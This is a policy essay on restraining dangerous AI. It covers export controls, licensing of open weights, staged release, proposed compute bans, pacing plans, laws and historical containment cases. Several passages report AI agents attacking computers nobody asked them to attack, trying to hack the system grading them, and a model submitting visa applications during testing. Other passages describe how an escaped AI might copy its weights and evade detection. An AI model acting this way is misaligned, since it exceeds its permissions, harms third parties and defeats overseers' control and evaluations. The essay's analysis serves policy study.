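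Export controls work more easily against closed American models than against open ones from anywhere. A US order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at once, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day.

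The legal basis for these controls remains uncertain. Officials imposed them in a letter to one company, and it is unclear whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad (Harvard Law Review).

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Governments can guard unpublished weights and restrict the chips needed to train the next model. Amodei relies most on chip controls, because China can produce only a limited number of its own chips. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling, weak enforcement and changes in algorithms have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It recommends combining several kinds of control, including limits on who can use models that run on a company's computers.

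### Licensing and the First Amendment

In the United States, a law requiring a licence to publish weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The encryption cases of the 1990s established some protection for source code, which programmers can read. Weights differ because they are lists of billions of numbers that mean little to anyone until a computer uses them.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It still classifies limits on open release as a prior restraint, a rule that requires people to get official permission before they publish. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules.

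Other lawyers disagree about whether a restriction would target speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law could restrict weights for what they enable people to do rather than for any idea they express. Another essay in Lawfare counters that language models represent expressive activity and that there is a strong case for treating the models themselves as speech. If courts agreed, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling purpose and was narrowly designed to achieve it.

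*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to settle the question. The Supreme Court set a precedent for such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, prove their case and get a prompt ruling from a judge. Similar rules for weights would make it harder for officials to suppress a model merely because they disliked its developer. But thorough safety testing can be slow, and a model released because officials missed a deadline could not be recalled.

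### Rules on hosting and business use

Rules can also apply to companies that distribute published models or use them in products. *Responsibility follows control* distinguishes what these two kinds of company can do. A repository, a website that stores models for download, can display a model's origin, check uploaded files and restrict access. A business that builds a product around a model decides what data and tools the model can reach, which actions need human approval and what records to keep.

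These rules can make a bank or a delivery company safer, but they have little effect on a criminal who already has a copy of the model. The House committees were concerned partly about American businesses' dependence on Chinese models, which they found were already widely used because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the software company Anysphere as the committees' main examples. Replacing a model can take months, so a restriction on business use will cost more the later it comes.

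So far the US government has avoided a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes limits on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American alternatives. In November officials were considering a milder measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

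### What a ban in one country would achieve

If the United States barred its companies from publishing a capable model, the ban would delay attackers until someone elsewhere published one as good. That might not take long. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most capable open-weight models are already Chinese.

American companies' decisions to keep their best models closed have probably mattered more. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers could have used it immediately. The House committees cite an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Withholding the weights therefore gave defenders about five more months before attackers had an open model with that skill.

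A ban on American releases could also shift users to Chinese models. An August essay in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train frontier models from scratch and will build on open ones. Without American open models, more of them would choose Chinese ones. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. This could reduce dependence on China, but it would do little to stop attackers who could still download a more dangerous model.

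Restrictions would achieve more if China applied them too. Amodei accepts that effective testing would have to be global, and thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China would also be at risk. AsiaOne reports that in September the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's commerce ministry cited AI systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own as one reason for its proposed controls. But neither government has agreed to withhold any class of models, and other countries could still publish them.

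### Weighing the costs against the added risk

Open models let businesses and public bodies compete without training a model from scratch or paying a frontier company for every task. They also let outside researchers examine their internal workings. The letter's signatories stress that customers can keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Anthropic's customers saw the value of this in June, when they lost access to two models overnight, because nobody could have withdrawn a model that they ran on their own computers.

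For countries without frontier companies, open weights offer some independence from American suppliers. The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europe could replace one dependence with another if it adopts Chinese models uncritically. A downloaded model will keep working, but its users may still rely on the developer for improved versions. Some new Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House committees.

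Defenders' access is harder to judge. A hospital can use an open model to test its software without sending private records to another company, but an attacker can use the same model without anyone watching. The committees point to break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. Public reports said the attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This is evidence of misuse, but it does not show whether the attacker would have failed without that model.

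*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. By this standard, banning a model that is no better than one already online would have drawbacks and provide almost no protection. The first open model to give many people a dangerous new ability could justify a restriction, even if a ban would only delay its spread.

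Measuring only the risk that each new model adds can miss a growing total, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten releases could each look harmless but together put a dangerous ability within everyone's reach. Regulators would therefore need to measure the total risk too.

### Staged release

A developer could release a model in stages, first giving it to vetted testers, then offering it online with safeguards, and publishing the weights only if neither stage reveals a serious danger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release along with technical safeguards and preparations for misuse. The early stages let people learn through use, as Gans recommends, while the developer can still withdraw the model.

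OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2, a text-writing model, in 2019. It published only a small version in February because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But two graduate students at Brown University had published their own version of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. The delay gave researchers time to study the model, but it could limit misuse only until someone else released an equivalent.

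Weights shared only with approved users can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. Letting people use a model on the developer's own computers is safer than sending them the weights, but it limits what outside researchers can examine.

A trial without incident also provides limited reassurance. The developer can watch how people use the safeguarded version, but can't learn from that what attackers could do after removing the safeguards. Testers have to examine that separately, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Commercial pressure may also shorten the stages. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, less time than open-source maintainers took on average to patch a serious flaw found through Project Glasswing.

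A developer could reduce the added risk by waiting until comparable weights are public. This would protect defenders' head start, but it doesn't help the first developer decide whether to publish. That developer still cannot undo publication, however many stages come before it.

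## Proposals to limit the training of more powerful AI

Because nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published, some researchers want governments to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. Their most far-reaching proposal is an international ban on training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. Most AI companies and governments that accept limits prefer milder ones, such as outside testing, audits and short delays between models.

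### A ban on large training runs

In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require countries to declare and monitor those above 10²². The limit is about a twentieth of the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. People could continue to use existing models.

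To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022, to keep the hardware in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could not easily break the ban alone.

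*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how the rest of such a system would work. Monitoring devices would check that nobody used the chips in these data centres for prohibited training. Governments would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because a few factories make virtually all of the most advanced ones. Governments would also restrict research that makes training more efficient or lets people spread a training run across many small clusters. Each country would enforce the rules at home and let other countries check its compliance. Barnett thinks the United States and China could agree first and then bring in their allies.

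### Checking what researchers do

Research is harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations used in the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft agreement would let anyone keep the equivalent of 16 H100s outside the monitored data centres. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

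Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need big clusters to find out which are worth using. Few people have the skills to advance the most capable models, and Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate. If governments made the research a crime, most companies and investors would abandon it. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

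Scher lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does, having paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. They could station inspectors permanently inside AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear power stations, and use AI to screen the companies' code. They could look for secret projects through intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers, search warrants and sting operations. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, although none has ever done so.

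AI systems may soon do much of the research on more powerful AI. Inspectors could monitor these systems closely without raising the legal and privacy objections that apply to monitoring people. But AI systems are easy to copy, and a small one could do research on a home computer, with no human researchers for inspectors to interview.

### Why training is easier to restrain than use

Barnett would restrict training because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few. A government has to watch a fairly small number of large data centres to prevent the training, but it has to watch every small cluster that could run the finished model to prevent people from using it.

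A developer also cannot easily prove that it has deleted a model. During training, it spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves intermediate versions. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Even if the developer deleted every copy, a rival government could not reliably confirm it.

Barnett defines a "catastrophically dangerous" model broadly, including a model that someone could modify to cause a catastrophe and one that could substantially help build such a model. Barnett warns that companies have strong incentives to build AI that automates AI research, partly because its danger is less obvious than that of a model that can cause a catastrophe directly.

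### Four ways governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* argues that governments should keep the ability to restrain AI even if they do not want to restrain it yet. Barnett describes four ways they could lose that ability.

Regulators could lose track of AI chips. Large data centres now hold most of the world's AI computing power, but smugglers, small buyers and governments with secret military sites could together hold enough chips for a large training run. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips. If chipmaking spread to many more factories, new chips would also become hard to track.

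The training threshold could stop working if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, or combine many clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. They could also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each problem, which a training limit would not cover.

Somebody could train a catastrophically dangerous model before governments act. Governments would then have to monitor that model's use as well as the training of new models, and if the weights leaked, they might be unable to stop people from running it.

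Political opposition could also prevent a ban that is still technically possible. The more businesses, armies and households depend on AI, the more they would lose if governments restricted it. This is Collingridge's problem of entrenchment. AI companies may lobby against limits, and rival countries may refuse inspections. A war between the United States and China would make an agreement very unlikely.

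Barnett thinks governments could reverse the effects of lobbying or a refusal to allow inspections. He expects that chips that have spread widely would be difficult to recover, and that advances in training methods or the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. These are his judgements, and he accepts that nobody knows where the points of no return are.

Barnett recommends several measures that would preserve the option to halt AI development without halting it now. Governments could require location trackers on new chips, encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and limit the spread of chipmaking equipment. AI companies would have to report their models' capabilities and any incidents. The United States and China could start sharing information about their data centres.

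### How quickly a threshold erodes

Developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If it falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of F is

t = ln F / ln r

Suppose a dangerous capability now takes 10²⁶ operations to train, 100 times as many as the draft agreement allows. Developers could train it within the limit after about 4.2 years if the number of operations needed fell 3-fold a year, or after about 1.1 years if it fell 60-fold a year.

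| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time for a 100-fold fall | Time for a 10,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

After a 10,000-fold fall in the computation needed for a training run, one chip could finish the run as quickly as 10,000 chips do now. Faster chips would make this possible sooner.

These times assume research continues at its present speed. If a research ban slowed progress to a tenth of that speed, the 100-fold fall would take about 42 years at the lowest rate and 11 at the highest. Progress might slow by less, since a few talented people or an automated research system could achieve a lot in secret. But without research limits, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the ban would gradually extend to computers that ordinary businesses own.

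### Plans to slow development

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement set no threshold and did not say who would enforce the ban. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a newer campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

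Others want the United States to start alone. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In response, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out four options. The simplest is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable.

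A longer-lasting option would require companies to devote at least 70 per cent of their computing to serving outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research that they publish almost in full. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making more powerful models in private. Alternatively, companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after they finish training a model before using it for AI research.

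Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk itself, with independent assessors enforcing the limit. Their example caps existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, at 1 per cent a month, or about 11 per cent over a year. Nobody can yet measure this risk that precisely, so the assessments would be subjective, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such assessments are vulnerable to government malice or incompetence.

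In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, in which a group of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. He wanted to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, have democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

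In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation, which *AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises. Frontier companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and government or licensed testers could block its training or release. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. They could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

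Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei, its CEO, had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's training from November until at least January.

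In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares Amodei's approach to slowing down only slightly in fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. If self-improving AI went through six more generations, as he assumes, 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, enough time for some safety research.

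In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the American political scientist Dave Karpf objects to letting companies decide the pace, pointing out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Commercial interest is a reason to give the decision to somebody else, though it does not make the proposal wrong. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts its central assumption, that careful working practices and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

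### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the commitments are voluntary. The text says it may make sense to turn them into law later.

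A federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees this work. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force then told companies to report such incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

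The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, and to adopt minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If an auditor finds a serious danger, the accord gives neither the auditor nor the government the power to stop the model.

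### Laws in Europe and the United States

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, and require companies to restrict, withdraw or recall them. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. It must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. But the act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, and it generally exempts research and development before then. It does not prohibit a large training run in California, and a company could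 use the resulting model privately for AI research.

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The largest must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model before they release it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not require developers to get a licence. A similar New York law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

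Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports state transparency laws but argues that AI is advancing too quickly for transparency alone to be enough. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

| Measure | When it acts | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Draft international agreement | Before training | Member governments |
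| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Before development | Not specified |
| Amodei's proposed law | Before training, internal use and release | Government or licensed testers |
| White House accord | During development and use | Only the company |
| EU AI Act | Mainly when a model enters the European market | European Commission, within the EU |
| California's law | Before release and after incidents | Only the company, although the state can seek fines |

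No measure now in force lets a public authority stop a company from training a model because the finished model might be too dangerous.

### Would rivals simply continue?

Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A country that stopped alone could lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. An international ban would also create a strong temptation to cheat. If a secret lead in AI gave one country a decisive military advantage, a small violation could matter more than a few hidden nuclear bombs.

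A ban on training more powerful AI might make matters worse if it later collapsed. Governments could stockpile chips during the ban, and companies might rush to train much larger models once it ended, before anyone had studied the intermediate ones.

Supporters reply that the draft agreement would not require any country to stop alone, and that it restricts chips and research partly to prevent such a rush. Lifland and colleagues argue that even a unilateral American slowdown would slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less capable. That is plausible, but Chinese companies could still make progress on their own. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. A unilateral pause of a few months might therefore preserve the lead, but one lasting several years probably would not.

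### Intrusive inspections and concentrated power

A research ban would also require governments to police ideas. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers and lie detector tests, though scientists have not shown that these tests are reliable for screening staff. Inspectors would need access to military data centres that governments prefer to hide. Researchers could face prison for work that looks like ordinary mathematics, and honest ones might avoid useful subjects to stay out of trouble.

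Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other. Satellite images, electricity use and sales records might also reduce the need to enter sensitive buildings. Nuclear inspections are a better precedent for monitoring data centres than for monitoring research, because inspectors had large objects to count, while a researcher can carry an important idea in a notebook. Monitoring large clusters of chips would also affect far fewer people than monitoring everyone able to improve an algorithm.

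Whoever ran a system for limiting AI training would have enormous power. Officials could decide which companies and countries were allowed to train models, favour their friends or exempt their own armed forces. If the United States and China wrote the rules, other countries might object to them, as India has objected to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Smaller companies could also find it harder to comply than the dominant firms.

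Supporters answer that an unrestricted race could also concentrate power in whichever company or government wins it. Scher stresses that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop their own frontier research. This addresses the charge that the draft protects today's leaders from competition, but the inspectors could still be unfair, and great powers could still reject their findings.

### Lost benefits and unproven danger

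Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a long halt would mean that a great many people die of diseases AI could have cured. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A ban would also hold back work on energy, materials and poverty. The harm from delay, B in the earlier inequality, could therefore be very large.

The draft agreement would reduce this loss by letting people use existing models, and Barnett would also allow some training of safe models for narrow purposes. Scientists could therefore continue to use AI to study diseases. How much they would lose depends on how much they could still achieve with current models, which nobody can know in advance.

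Critics can also argue that the danger is unproven. Nobody has built superintelligence, and predictions that it would escape control depend on theory and tests of weaker systems. Barnett accepts that tests often miss important capabilities and that there may be no clear warning before a point of no return. But if governments treated the lack of a warning as a reason to act, no amount of safe experience could show that a ban was unnecessary. Early fears about gene splicing turned out to be exaggerated, which scientists learned partly by continuing the work under safety rules.

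Barnett replies that proof may come only when it is too late to act on it. Supporters can also point to real incidents. The agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face case injured nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that a more capable group with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can act against their developers' wishes, though it is much weaker evidence that a more powerful system would cause human extinction.

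Part of the disagreement is about what people could learn during a delay. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He thinks current models provide plenty of evidence and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a slowdown would be more useful now than in 2023. But if the most serious problems appear only in more powerful systems, research on current models might not reveal them, and scientists would face the same difficulty as with mirror bacteria.

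### If a system escaped control

Without a ban, governments might have to respond after an AI system has begun acting against its operators. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Elika Somani and colleagues at RAND Europe divide this response into detecting the incident, alerting the right people and containing the system.

While an AI system remains on its developer's computers, staff can disconnect it, cancel its passwords and shut down the chips it runs on. Detecting a problem is likely to be the main difficulty, because a company running thousands of AI agents may not notice right away that some are doing something other than their assigned work. Reporting rules help other companies learn from an incident, but California's usual 15-day deadline is far too long for a system that could copy itself in hours.

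The problem becomes much harder if the system copies its weights to other computers. Investigators would have to find every copy, often with help from cloud companies and police in other countries. Ordinary malware has often survived efforts to remove it. In January 2021 police from several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a network of hijacked computers, but criminals had begun to rebuild it by November. An advanced AI system might also try to avoid detection, earn money and rent more computing power.

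Barnett points to extreme options that the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer examined in 2025. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics over a wide area. Another is to shut down the global internet. Vermeer also considered specialised AI programs that would hunt the escaped system or compete with it for computers.

These measures could fail and still do enormous harm. An electromagnetic pulse could disable hospitals and water systems while shielded data centres kept working. An internet shutdown would interrupt payments and food deliveries and make it harder for the people fighting the AI system to coordinate. Neither would erase a copy of the AI system on a disconnected hard drive. Releasing another powerful AI system to track down the first could create a second problem.

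Governments would have a better chance of shutting down a model if they prepared earlier. They could agree whom to call, rehearse shutdowns with cloud companies and decide in advance who may order them. Tracking chips would help with shutdowns as well as with a training ban. A large model needs several powerful chips to run, so investigators with an up-to-date register of chips would know which data centres to check and disconnect first. They would still miss smuggled chips, and the register would become less useful as developers learned to run capable models on ordinary computers.

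## Which features made containment possible

Supporters of a limit on AI training hope that advanced chips can serve the same purpose in controlling AI as enrichment plants do in nuclear control. Earlier cases suggest which features make containment work. The nine cases include three pairs, so the table compares twelve technologies. "Benefit given up" means what people lose by having to obey the restriction.

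| Technology | When control came | Producers | Chokepoint | Visibility of violations | Substitutes | Benefit given up | Reversibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Before use in war | Few | None | Low; intent is hard to prove | Guns, dazzlers | Small | High before use; injuries permanent | Main ban has held |
| Landmines | After a century of use | Over 50 countries | None | Medium | Partial | Large for states fearing invasion | Slow clearance | Stocks destroyed; five states left |
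| Gene splicing | Before wide use | Few laboratories at first | Research funding | Medium | Weakened bacteria | Small; short delay | High for the rules | Rules held, then relaxed |
| Mirror bacteria | Before anyone made them | None yet | Funding, rare skills | Low | Chemical synthesis | Small | Probably none after escape | Nobody has made them; no binding ban |
| Nuclear weapons | After first use, before wide spread | Few | Enrichment and reprocessing | High at declared sites | Allies' protection | Large for some states | Some states disarmed | Nine countries have them |
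| Strong encryption | As it spread | Many | None | Low | Foreign products | Large | None for copied software | Determined users got it |
| Leaded petrol | After wide use | Few additive makers | Additive factories | High | Other ways to stop knocking | Modest | Lasting harm to children | Ended for cars after 98 years |
| CFCs | After wide use, before most harm | Few | Chemical factories | High; air samples show them | Developed under the treaty | Modest | Slow | Almost gone |
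| Sexual deepfakes | After wide harm | Many | Partial: app stores, payment firms | High online, low in private | Consensual images | Small for society | Low | Tools still widely used |
| Advanced cyber models | Before general release | Few | Developer's computers | High for the developer | Rival models | Medium for excluded defenders | High until weights spread | About seven months' head start |
| Open-weight models | Rarely before release | Several | The moment of publication | High at release, low afterwards | Closed models | Large | None | Still spreading |
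| Large AI training runs | Proposed before training | Few | Advanced chips | High for large clusters | Existing models | Possibly very large | Low once a model spreads | Untried |

Early control was neither necessary nor sufficient for containment. Governments restricted lasers early and CFCs late, and both restrictions largely worked. The United States controlled encryption before the public widely used it, but determined users still got the software.

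Containment worked best when the people who had to stop would lose little by stopping, or when they needed something scarce to continue. Armies had other ways to disable a soldier, and chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs. Some countries badly wanted nuclear weapons but struggled to get the material. Regulators of encryption had neither advantage, because businesses needed it and anyone could copy it. Society's loss alone is a poor guide to whether a technology can be contained. Society would lose little without nudifiers, which make sexual deepfakes, but many people want to use them and no single company controls the supply.

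Twelve technologies are too few to prove that these features were decisive. Even with only two possible values each, the seven features listed before the result in the table could combine in 128 ways, so other explanations could fit equally well. Several entries are also rough judgements, and the newest restrictions have had little time to fail.

### Telling weapons from civilian technology

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), a larger study by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, supports part of this pattern. It covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. It splits some of them into separate periods because the technology changed, for a total of 29 episodes.

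Vaynman and Volpe scored each episode on two features. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access to catch cheating when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is used almost everywhere. They call the combination of these problems a "dead zone" for arms control.

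| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 episodes, both with agreements; for example, long-range missiles after 1970 | 16 episodes, all with agreements, though victors imposed three on defeated countries; for example, warships |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 episodes, three with agreements; for example, nuclear technology | 5 episodes, one with an agreement but no verification; for example, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology |

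The most convincing evidence comes from technologies that moved between these groups. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits.

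Space weapons became harder to restrict as the purpose of a spacecraft became harder to identify. In 1967 governments could ban strategic weapons in orbit without inspections, because early military and scientific satellites were easy to tell apart. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, while American officials feared that inspections would expose military secrets.

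Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is fairly isolated from the rest of the economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry, but an inspector in a power station would learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. This isolation helps explain why countries accepted intrusive nuclear inspections.

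Vaynman and Volpe studied whether states could design agreements, not whether those agreements contained the technology. They also count motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, although they record no attempt to restrict them. States may just not have wanted to. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) give more weight to whether states want restrictions. In their comparison of past arms control, success depends partly on a weapon's military value relative to how horrible people think it is. This better explains the European withdrawals from the landmine treaty, since mines were no harder to recognise in 2025 than in 1997.

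### Technologies that people left unbuilt

People have also restrained technologies without treaties. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. His inventory contains about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation.

The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Other delays were accidental, as when English inventors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

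Some of the explanations are doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring. But batteries were also poor at the time, which would have limited touring whatever buyers thought. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to separate, and that some projects ended because they looked too expensive or unworkable.

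He finds that restraint was easier when development was long and uncertain and offered no profitable products along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked the technology. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker in AI. Companies can sell each new model while they work towards a more powerful one.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases in which people resisted a technology despite strong incentives to pursue it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what three of these decisions cost:

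| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, which would deliberately cool the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition, accidents and political decisions |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards, which take more blame for harm than credit for benefits |

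These large figures do not show that anyone resisted an equally large personal temptation. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as the biggest reason to doubt the comparison. Faster vaccine trials would have helped the public enormously, but it is unclear how much of that value a drug company could have captured. AI developers expect to profit directly, so their temptation may be stronger even if the benefit to society is no larger.

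The geoengineering case also shows that informal restraint can depend heavily on a few respected people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

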